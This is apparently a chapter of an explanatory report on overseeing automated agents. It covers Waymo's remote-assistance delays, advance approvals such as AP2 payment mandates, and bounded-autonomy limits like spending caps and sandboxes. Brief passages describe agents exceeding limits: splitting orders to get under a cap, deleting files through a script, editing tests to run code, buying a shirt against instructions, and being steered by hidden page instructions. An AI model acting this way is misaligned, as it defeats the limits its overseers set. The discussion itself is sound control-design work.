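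Smith, a law professor, has long argued for a stricter definition of the "minimal risk condition", the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot carry on. He thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached that condition. He would arguably class such a car as Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning it still depends on a person to take over. Waymo presents its cars as fully autonomous.

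Other companies describe a different default. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey in a February 2026 letter that a car that loses its connection keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

In the blackout, though, the connection seems to have worked and the answers were slow, so the cars kept waiting. It would be safer to start a timer when the car sends its request and have the car pull over if no answer arrives in time, whatever the reason for the delay. This would not always work, because a car at the front of a junction may have to cross before it can park, and in gridlock there may be nowhere to go. The time limit therefore has to be short enough for the car to act before traffic closes in around it.

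### What is known about the reviewers

At a conference held by the regulator on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative refused to give the number of stopped cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the number of stops.

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March. The company apologised and took responsibility for its poor communication on the evening of the incident. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives would not disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators the company had relative to its fleet, or when it would have more capacity. KQED reports that they also gave no figure for the extra staff hired to handle surges. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the long hotline calls with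 a state law that, from 1 July 2026, requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

Waymo had already disclosed in its letter to Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time. On its blog, Waymo (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. The letter puts the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds". Markey had also asked for the worst-case time, but Waymo did not give one.

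The average wait over a day can be under a minute even if reviewers fall far behind for an hour. If 4,700 requests each wait 10 seconds for an answer and another 300 each wait 11 minutes, the average wait is 49 seconds.

The number of assistants alone does not explain the backlog. If 70 were working that evening and each answer took 30 seconds, they could have handled 140 requests a minute and answered one request from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes. The trouble lasted much longer, so the cars may have sent more requests at one junction after another. If 500 cars each sent a request every two minutes, the assistants would have received 250 a minute, more than they could answer.

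It is also possible that only some assistants could take these requests, because Waymo passes each one to somebody certified for that type. Smith suspected poor handling of the queue, which he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Such handling can cause "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a staff shortage. Settling the question would require minute-by-minute figures for requests and answers.

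Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. The report criticises Waymo for employing assistants in the Philippines, partly because signals take 250 milliseconds to travel one way, compared with 150 from centres in the United States. That extra tenth of a second makes no difference to a car that has been waiting for minutes, though there may be other reasons to object to overseas staff.

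### Shortening the queue

The obvious remedy is more staff, but hiring enough to cover the worst hour is expensive. In the example of 300 requests in 10 minutes, preventing a backlog would take 30 reviewers instead of 10, and most of them would have little to do the rest of the time. With 20 reviewers, 100 requests would still be waiting after the 10 minutes, and clearing them would take 5 more. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Backup staff would help only if they could start within minutes.

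A company can also take cars off the road when its reviewers get too busy. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it monitors the workload of its remote staff in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. This should help, because on 20 December nearly an hour passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of service. But withdrawing a fleet takes time. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and its cars were still causing trouble two hours later.

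Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. If 15 of the 300 requests are urgent, they arrive at 1.5 a minute, and ten reviewers can handle them almost at once while the rest wait slightly longer. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems. It is hard to know which requests are urgent. A stopped car may be unable to detect that an ambulance three vehicles back needs to get through, and in the blackout the people who did know were on hold. A triage system therefore must let first responders skip the queue.

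The right order also depends on whether a late answer is still useful. If each request expires after two minutes, first come, first served is a poor rule in a surge, because reviewers soon spend all their time on requests that have already expired. Taking the newest first would let them answer about 100 of the 300 in time instead of about 30. Newest first would be a bad rule for cars, because a car that has blocked a street for 20 minutes still needs an answer. For cars, it makes more sense to start with the one whose release would free the most others.

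When hundreds of requests depend on the same fact, a reviewer can check it once and answer them all. A reviewer might spend five minutes confirming that a district has lost power, then send that answer to every car there, replacing 300 minutes of separate reviews. Waymo now has a system for marking a blackout area. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, told the hearing that cars in a marked area no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

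A batch answer is safe only for the part of the question that all the cars share. A remote assistant can tell every car in a district that the power is out, but each car still has to judge for itself whether a pedestrian is crossing. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. If an assistant gave a whole fleet wrong information, many cars could make the same mistake at once. A batch answer should therefore cover a limited area and expire unless somebody renews it.

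The easiest remedy is probably to send fewer requests. For the single reviewer, reducing requests from 57 to 50 an hour cuts the time to an answer from 20 minutes to 6. Waymo seems to have room to do this, since its cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person answers. Fewer requests also make it easier for reviewers to pay attention to each one. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued after the blackout that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the extra check.

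He may be right about dark signals, given the thousands that the cars crossed. But some confirmations presumably stop a car from making a mistake, and a company should find out how often before it removes them. It can compare the assistants' past answers with what the car would have done alone. If the two almost never differ, the check mostly adds delay.

These changes fix the problem with dark traffic signals, but the next problem that affects many cars at once may be different. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, the company paused its service there again after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Faster answers from remote assistants cannot fix an empty battery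 or a flooded street, so a fleet also needs a way to get its cars out of traffic before they stop.

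## Pre-authorization: deciding before the occasion arises

Once Waymo has marked a blackout area, its cars can cross dark junctions there without asking anyone, because a person has already made that decision. People can pre-authorize any action they can describe beforehand in the same way. The agent then only has to recognize when the action is called for and take it in time.

A person who approves an action in advance can take a day to think it over, but has to decide without seeing the case. The quality of the approval therefore depends on how well it describes the cases it covers.

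### The parts of an advance approval

In the ransomware attack described earlier, the company could have approved the first, narrow block beforehand. A usable approval might have looked like this:

- Grantor: the head of security, who has the power to order such a block in person.
- Action: block one computer's connections to one address and port.
- Conditions: the computer has downloaded a suspicious file from that address, and it is not on a list of critical machines.
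- Limits: one hour per block, and at most five computers a day.
- Expiry: the end of the month, unless the grantor renews it.
- Revocation: anyone on the security team can withdraw it, with effect before the next block.
- Record: each block is logged with the approval it relied on and the evidence that triggered it.

The law firm Goodwin gives similar advice to companies whose agents make payments. Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) adds that the approval should specify how much discretion the agent has over details the user didn't mention. It also warns that a ticked checkbox is not a sufficient record, because it doesn't establish what the person reviewed.

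When the occasion arises, software outside the agent's control should make these checks:

1. The approval is genuine and names this agent.
2. Nobody has withdrawn it, and it has not expired or run out of permitted uses.
3. The conditions hold now, according to a source that the agent cannot edit.
4. The exact action falls within the limits.

The software should then record the use before it allows the action. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could both count as the last permitted use. If any check fails, the agent has to ask a person or fall back on its timeout default. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding this way every time an agent calls an outside tool, instead of granting one broad permission at the start of a task.

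### When a rule is better than a slow reviewer

An advance approval will sometimes let through an action that a reviewer would have refused. Let x be the share of such bad cases among those that match the rule, and R the chance that a reviewer would have answered in time. A good action is worth g, and a bad one does harm b. Compared with asking and refusing on silence, the rule is better if

(1 − R) × (1 − x) × g > x × b.

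The left side is the value of the good actions that a late answer would have lost, and the right side is the harm from the bad actions that a reviewer would have stopped.

Suppose a good action is worth 100 and a bad one is worth −400. In the login-code example, the reviewer had a 39% chance of answering in time, so the rule is better than waiting for approval as long as fewer than about 13% of the matching cases are bad. If the reviewer answers in time 90% of the time, the bad share has to stay below about 2.4%. An approval can therefore include the hours when it applies, since a rule that is sensible at 3 a.m. may be too risky at noon, when a reviewer is more likely to answer in time.

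### Buying tickets for an absent buyer

Popular concert tickets can sell out before a buyer looks at their phone. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that lets an agent prove to a shop and a payment company what its user authorized. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the buyer is away. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited tickets as soon as they go on sale. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, now oversees the protocol.

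AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who asks an agent to get two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The agent turns the request into two documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what to buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much to pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment, such as the provider of the buyer's digital wallet. Both are "open" because nobody knows the final order yet. The buyer reads them on a screen that no language model controls and approves them with a fingerprint or similar check.

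For the tickets, the main fields might look like this:

| What it settles | Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of mandate | `vct` | `mandate.checkout.open.1` or `mandate.payment.open.1` |
| Which agent may use it | `cnf` | The agent's public key |
| What to buy | `checkout.line_items` | Two tickets from a list of acceptable ticket codes |
| From whom | `checkout.allowed_merchants` and `payment.allowed_payees` | The official ticket seller |
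| How much to pay | `payment.amount_range` | At most 100000 cents, in US dollars |
| When to pay | `payment.execution_date` | Within an hour of the sale opening |
| Which order the payment is for | `payment.reference` | A code computed from the open checkout mandate |
| Creation and expiry | `iat` and `exp` | Today, and one hour after the sale opens |

For repeat purchases, `payment.agent_recurrence` sets how often and how many times the agent may buy, and `payment.budget` caps the total. The definition of `payment.amount_range` specifies whole cents, but the example beside it has a maximum of 100.50, so a programmer could easily set a limit that is wrong by a factor of 100.

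When the sale opens, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs a statement of the cart's contents. The agent then writes "closed" mandates for that exact cart and signs them with its own key. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate, including the amount and the payee, and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the tickets against the buyer's list, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The agent receives signed receipts. Each closed mandate contains codes computed from the signed cart and from the open mandate, so an investigator can trace the purchase back to what the buyer approved.

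If the buyer's instructions are vague, the purchase may still have to wait for a person. No standard field exists for "close to the main stage", so the agent has to translate it into ticket codes, which the seller may not publish until the sale opens. A merchant that can't tell whether an order fits the mandate can return the error `unresolved_constraint`. This can bring the buyer back to approve the purchase in person, but the tickets may be gone by then.

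AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. It also recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, but the checks it lists for merchants and wallet providers don't include whether the buyer has withdrawn approval. A short expiry is therefore probably more dependable protection than the option to withdraw.

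### Who pays if the agent misreads the mandate

If the agent buys tickets for the wrong night, AP2 provides signed evidence of what each party saw but leaves others to settle the dispute. In the United States, the outcome depends partly on how the buyer paid.

With a debit card, the buyer will probably have no claim against the bank. Goodwin explains that the law presumes a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. With a credit card, the buyer can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. The US caps on a consumer's losses from unauthorized transactions may not help here, because the purchase may count as authorized. Those caps are typically $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to Davis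 Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

The buyer might instead seek the money from the agent's provider. Goodwin considers this question unresolved. The outcome would depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests assigning losses in advance, for example to whichever party could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

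Where the mistake entered also matters. If the agent wrote the wrong night into the mandate and the buyer signed it, every later check will pass and the records will count against the buyer. If the mandate had the right night, the merchant should have rejected the order, and the buyer has a stronger case. The buyer's most important review is therefore the one before signing.

OpenAI has so far avoided the problem by requiring users to approve every purchase an agent makes through ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026. Wagman calls an agent with that restriction a faster checkout button. The restriction seems reasonable while nobody knows who would pay for mistakes, but it prevents an agent from buying tickets while the user is asleep.

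### Standing orders in hospitals

Hospitals have used advance approval for much longer. A standing order lets nurses give a particular treatment or test to any patient who meets written criteria, without a new order from a physician. Under such an order, a nurse might take blood as soon as a patient with signs of infection arrives. Suppose a physician can see the patient after 20 minutes and the laboratory needs 40 minutes for the test. Taking the blood on arrival means the result is ready after 40 minutes instead of 60.

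*Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a hospital programme in Wenzhou, China, that includes steps of this kind. Septic shock is a severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Guidelines call for five steps within an hour, and the programme gave nurses a different amount of freedom in each.

| Step | Target | What the nurse needs |
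|---|---|---|
| Measure lactate, a sign of poor blood flow | Sample within 15 minutes | The protocol |
| Take blood cultures | Within 30 minutes | The protocol |
| Give antibiotics | Within an hour | A verified order |
| Give fluids | 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight | A physician's order |
| Give drugs to raise blood pressure | Keep mean pressure at 65 mmHg or more | A physician's order |

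The researchers compared patients treated before and after the programme began in August 2023, matching 262 from each period by their characteristics. Under the programme, 62 patients (23.66%) received all five steps within an hour, compared with 37 (14.12%) before it. Fewer patients died within 28 or 90 days, and adverse events became less common, including harms that overtreatment can cause, such as fluid overload and kidney injury from antibiotics.

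The comparison can't show how much of this came from letting nurses start tests, because the hospital introduced an alert system, a response team and a checklist at the same time. The timing figures came mainly from checklist records, but the earlier group had no standard checklist, so part of the improvement could be better record-keeping. The earlier period also included China's large Covid wave of the winter of 2022–23, which may have slowed care.

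The main timing result is the share of patients treated within the hour, so it cannot be converted into minutes saved. The study also does not give a rate of unnecessary testing, because it included only patients who had septic shock. To find that rate, a hospital would have to count every patient who set off the alert.

More than three-quarters of patients still missed the one-hour target, perhaps partly because three of the five steps needed an order. That requirement is understandable, since a needless blood test does little harm, while a large volume of fluid can be dangerous for a patient with a weak heart. The same division would suit many AI agents. An agent can collect logs or prepare a replacement server under advance approval, so the person who decides whether to switch servers has less to wait for.

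### How permission grows too broad

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can write allow-rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for Bash, a program that runs text commands. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts with "python". A Python program can do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger.

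Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited permission. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, about 24% of all users did. Either figure is high, and Anthropic reports that the share is growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, it would rise by 26 points in half a year.

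Broad rules appeal to users because a single one stops nearly all interruptions, while a narrow rule stops only one kind, and because the drawbacks of a broad rule stay hidden until something goes wrong. Banning broad rules would not necessarily make users safer, since paid testers in the same article approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Even a rule that looks narrow can be broad in practice. A user might allow only the command that runs a project's tests. But if the agent can edit the tests, it can put any code into them and then run that code with permission.

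Anthropic's answer is to set aside the broadest allow-rules but keep narrower ones in auto mode, where an automatic reviewer checks the agent's actions. Allow-rules could also expire after a month unless the user renews them. At renewal, the software could list the commands each rule had allowed and propose a narrower rule that would have covered them.

### Conditions that no longer hold

A permission can outlast its original purpose. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one, using account access the user may have granted weeks earlier. The retailer sees a valid permission and completes the sale, because only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy.

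The article's remedy is to attach limits to each task and send them with the request, so that the retailer can enforce them too. For the shirt, the limits might allow 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the US standards agency NIST to work on ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. However, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the different companies' records.

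A later instruction should be able to narrow an older permission immediately, but widening that permission should require a new approval.

Facts can also change before a permission expires. If the concert moves to a day when the buyer is abroad, the price, the seller and the ticket codes may all still fit the mandate, so the software could buy a ticket the buyer can't use. An expiry date limits how long this mistake is possible, but it can't detect the change. The grantor should write down the assumptions most likely to fail, such as the date of the concert, and have the software check them just before the purchase.

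### Cases made to fit the rule

An agent that may spend up to $1,000 per order can split a $1,500 purchase into two orders. A coding agent that isn't allowed to delete files directly can write a Python script that deletes them. Either agent may do this just to finish its task, in a way the rule doesn't prevent, without intending to deceive anyone.

An outsider might also hide instructions on a product page to make the agent choose a bad offer within the buyer's limits. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a valid signature does not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if somebody has manipulated the information behind it. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such manipulation, and relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. In the ticket example, a deceived agent could still waste up to $1,000 on poor seats from the official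 seller.

A rule is harder to get around if its conditions depend on facts from somebody who gains nothing from the approval. AP2 meets this standard only in part. The wallet provider checks the amount and the payee, but the merchant, who wants to make the sale, checks whether the goods match the buyer's list. If no disinterested source exists, the grantor can at least look for suspicious patterns. For example, many orders at $990 under a $1,000 limit probably mean that somebody has learned the limit.

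## Bounded autonomy: limits that hold without a reviewer

Pre-authorization works for actions that someone can describe beforehand, but an agent that manages a computer network or a budget meets too many different situations to describe in advance. Under bounded autonomy, the overseer sets only the limits, and the agent chooses its own actions within them. The concert-goer in the last section, who approved one kind of purchase, might instead give the agent $1,000 a month for entertainment and let it choose what to buy.

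Software enforces the limit whether or not anyone is watching, so nobody has to respond in time. But the agent may still use its whole allowance badly, so the overseer should set the limit at an amount they could accept losing.

### Kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restricts | Example | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | The size of one action | No purchase above $10 | Many small purchases |
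| Cumulative | The total over a period | $1,000 a month | Spending the whole $1,000 in two minutes |
| Rate | The amount in a short time | $20 an hour | A slow loss that goes on for months |
| Reach | The files, accounts or machines the agent can touch | One project's files | Damage to those files |
| Reversibility | Actions that nobody can undo | Archive files, never delete them | Harm done before somebody undoes the action |

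A limit on each action is the easiest to write, but it doesn't limit the total. An agent that may spend $10 at a time and buys something every second will spend $36,000 in an hour. A cumulative cap of $1,000 would stop it after 100 seconds. A rate limit of $20 an hour would spread the same $1,000 over 50 hours, which gives somebody time to notice.

Insulin pumps have the same gap. They limit the size of a single dose, but generally not how often doses can be repeated. OpenAPS, a project that publishes a free design for people with diabetes who build their own automated insulin systems, warns that software that mistakenly kept repeating a dose command could deliver a lethal amount.

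Small amounts can also add up across agents. If a company gives 50 agents a cap of $1,000 each, it has $50,000 at risk, and a shared fault could make them all spend their full caps on the same day. The company therefore also needs a cap on the total.

### How far an agent can overshoot

A cap doesn't stop an agent at exactly the chosen amount. The software has to measure what the agent has used, notice that it has reached the cap and cut it off, and the agent carries on in the meantime. So

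worst exposure ≈ cap + rate of accumulation × time needed to stop.

Exposure here means the amount at stake, which may be more than the amount finally lost.

Google's spending caps for its Gemini models are a simple example. Stephen and Babar explain in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (2026) that the caps take about ten minutes to act and that users pay for whatever they spend in the meantime. An agent that spends $2 a minute under a $500 cap could cost $520. If a fault made it start 100 copies of itself, spending would rise to $200 a minute and the total could reach $2,500. The formula must use the fastest rate a fault could produce, which may be far above the usual rate.

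An overseer who knows what loss is affordable can turn the formula round:

cap = affordable loss − fastest rate × time needed to stop.

If the overseer can afford to lose $500, stopping the agent takes ten minutes, and the rate limit is $10 a minute, the cap should be $400, because the agent could spend another $100 before it stops. At $200 a minute, no cap is low enough, because the agent could spend $2,000 during the delay. The overseer would have to slow the agent down or find a quicker way to stop it.

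In the forum post *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a user reports setting a €600 limit and being charged €1,006.55. If the account is accurate and the limit took effect ten minutes late, spending averaged about €41 a minute during the delay.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software began to buy and sell shares that no customer had ordered, and its staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to an incomplete update of the router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

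1. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, it moved the part that counted how much of a customer's order the router had already filled, and did not test the old function again.
2. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work.
3. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with that setting started the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted what it had bought or sold.

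The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. These positions totaled about $6.65 billion and grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order probably would not have stopped these orders. Knight did limit the price of each order to within 9.5% of the best market price, but that limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 orders did.

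Knight's staff had nearly an hour and a half to find the mistake before trading began at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the old function. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the software could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, which the unwanted positions would have passed in less than a second at their average pace. Nothing connected the limit to the router, so the orders continued.

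Knight's main risk monitor could not stop orders either. It showed positions only after the trades and relied on a person to watch it. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the viewer had to memorize them. In heavy trading it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The account mixed positions from several sources, which made it harder for staff to tell where the positions came from.

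Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its technicians searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse, because incoming orders then started the old function on those servers too.

The table applies the exposure formula to a scenario in which the $2 million limit had cut off the router automatically. It uses the average pace and assumes that Knight would have lost the same share of its positions, about 7%.

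| Time from reaching the limit to the last order | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $4.5 million | $0.3 million |
| 1 minute | $150 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $742 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes, roughly what happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The smaller losses are probably overestimates, because Knight's own trading moved prices and a smaller position would have moved them less. Even so, a person who needed only five minutes to understand the problem and stop the trading would have been nearly a minute too late to keep the positions under $600 million. An automatic cut-off would have left that person with a much smaller problem.

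The SEC also points out that Knight could have compared the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it. This seems an especially good limit because both numbers rise together on a busy day, so it could be tight without blocking ordinary business. Millions of orders leaving after only 212 had entered would have stood out almost at once.

### What the market access rule requires

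A rule against this kind of accident was already in force. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set total of credit or capital;
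- reject orders outside suitable limits on price or size, judged one by one or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer cannot raise them. It must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

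The rule limits each order, the total, and short bursts of orders, and the software must apply these limits before it sends an order. Knight's monitor could not meet that requirement, no matter how carefully someone watched it. Unlike an exchange-wide halt, these limits stop only the broker with the problem.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) said was the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had reviewed its controls before the accident, but had mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. After another system traded on leftover test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight had fixed that system without looking for the same weakness elsewhere.

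### Insulin: 288 decisions a day

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to supply it themselves. Too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor to a pump and adjusts the dose about every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If a patient needed one minute to approve each adjustment, the approvals would take nearly five hours a day and make sleep impossible. With most systems, the patient still enters meals, but otherwise the software adjusts the insulin alone.

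OpenAPS describes its dose limits in unusual detail. Its original version cannot give single doses at all. It can only change the rate at which the pump delivers insulin in the background, so repeating a command merely makes the same rate last slightly longer. The rate may not exceed the lowest of three values:

- the maximum set on the pump;
- three times the highest rate in the patient's normal daily schedule;
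- four times the rate scheduled for the current time.

Suppose the scheduled rate is 0.8 units an hour now and never exceeds 1.0, and the pump's maximum is 5. The ceiling is then 3.0 units an hour. Each command lasts about 30 minutes, after which the pump returns to the normal schedule. If the connection failed just after a command for 3.0 units an hour, the patient would receive at most 1.1 units more than planned.

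OpenAPS chose these ceilings so that the patient can always counteract the extra insulin by eating something sugary. This limit is based on reversibility and relies on the patient noticing in time, so a sleeping patient needs an alarm first. Stopping the pump is not enough by itself, because insulin already in the body keeps working, and even the fast-acting kind takes more than an hour to peak.

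The design also limits the total active insulin the software may add beyond what the patient has chosen to take. This limit is zero by default, so a new system can reduce insulin but can hardly raise it until the user allows more. A later version gives small single doses, each limited to a third of the insulin the patient seems to need. Before giving one, it checks the pump's records in case another controller has just given a dose.

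Commercial systems use similar limits, but these differ across the five systems compared by ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators. Omnipod 5 can raise the background rate to at most four times its usual level and gives no automatic single doses. Tandem's t:slim X2 can give an automatic correction dose at most once an hour, while the MiniMed 780G can give one as often as every five minutes.

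When the sensor stops sending data, a system needs a fallback mode, because shutting off the insulin would be dangerous. Omnipod 5 switches after 20 minutes to a steady rate based on the patient's past needs, and the t:slim X2 returns to the rates programmed into the pump. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner*, a study of these programmed rates, warns that a badly chosen one can leave the patient's blood sugar persistently too high or too low. The iLet can continue for up to 72 hours if the patient enters finger-prick readings, but it then stops delivering insulin until the sensor is back, so its users need another supply of insulin.

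Alarms bring in a person when the limits may no longer be enough. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump asks users to check their blood sugar if it has delivered either the maximum amount of insulin or none for a long time. Either may mean the sensor is wrong or insulin is not reaching the body. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), a US regulation for the software that controls such pumps, requires safe treatment to continue when devices lose contact. The software must also record its commands, its alarms, and whether anyone acknowledged the alarms.

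### Do the limits keep patients safe?

*Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues) is the largest recent comparison, covering 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg. It compared those whose pumps adjusted insulin delivery automatically with those who had a pump and a sensor but made the adjustments themselves.

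| Outcome | Automated | Not automated |
|---|---|---|
| Time with blood sugar in the target range | 64% | 52% |
| Severe low blood sugar, per 100 patients a year | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Coma from low blood sugar, per 100 patients a year | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis, per 100 patients a year | 1.74 | 0.96 |

Patients using automation spent nearly three more hours a day with their blood sugar in the target range. The difference in severe low blood sugar could be due to chance, but comas were clearly less common. Ketoacidosis was clearly more common, especially among patients whose blood sugar was already badly controlled. The study was not randomised, though the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

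Randomised trials had similar results. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that automation also added about three hours a day in range in a trial of 102 children under six. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, patients who started with fairly good control spent about 70 fewer minutes a day with low blood sugar if they used an automated pump instead of injections. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, which combines several trials, found ketoacidosis about twice as common with automation, though there were only eight cases. It had too little data on severe low blood sugar to show whether automation made it more or less common.

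*Effects of automated insulin delivery systems on glucose control* (Singh, Imberg and colleagues, 2026) reports no ketoacidosis and four cases of severe low blood sugar among 142 Swedish adults over a median of 1.7 years. All four involved exercise, doses the patients gave themselves, or both. The study had no comparison group, but the cases show that a limit on the software does not cover what the person does.

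These studies compare whole systems, so they can't show how much the dose limits contributed. Still, we would expect this pattern from limits that mainly prevent too much insulin. A maximum dose doesn't help a patient whose tube has come loose. The software may order more and more insulin while none reaches the patient, and ADCES advises patients to replace the tubing if their blood sugar stays high without explanation. An overseer who sets only upper limits may need a separate alarm to detect harm from an agent doing too little.

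### Sandboxes, spending caps and narrow credentials

Software agents can have the same kinds of limit. A sandbox is an environment where an agent can run programs but can reach only the files and network addresses that somebody has opened to it. The last section mentioned a coding agent that gets around a ban on deleting files by writing a Python script. In a sandbox, the script can't delete files outside the sandbox either, because the restriction applies to everything the agent runs, whereas an automatic reviewer has to recognise what each command will do.

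If the agent works in a sandbox on a copy of the files, a person can discard the copy when something goes wrong. The person then needs to review the work only before it leaves the sandbox, and an hour's delay at that point usually matters less than an hour's delay at every step. Network access is harder to make safe because nobody can call back data the agent has sent to a stranger. A flaw in the sandbox could also let the agent out, so the sandbox should not contain passwords that would be useful elsewhere.

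Spending caps limit the charges an agent can run up. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. After a cap takes effect, requests in progress still finish and storage still costs money. An agent with access to an ineligible service could spend there without a cap, so caps have to be combined with credentials that work only for the services and data the task needs.

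How long a key lasts and how fast an agent can use it also matter. Suppose a key lasts an hour and nobody can cancel it sooner. An agent that reads 200 customer records a minute could copy 12,000 before the key expires, while one that reads 10 a minute could copy 600.

A limit does not constrain an agent that can change it. Google Cloud requires a specific permission to set or lift a cap, and the agent's credentials should not include it. The market access rule keeps the financial limits under the broker's control for the same reason.

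### When the limit blocks the urgent action

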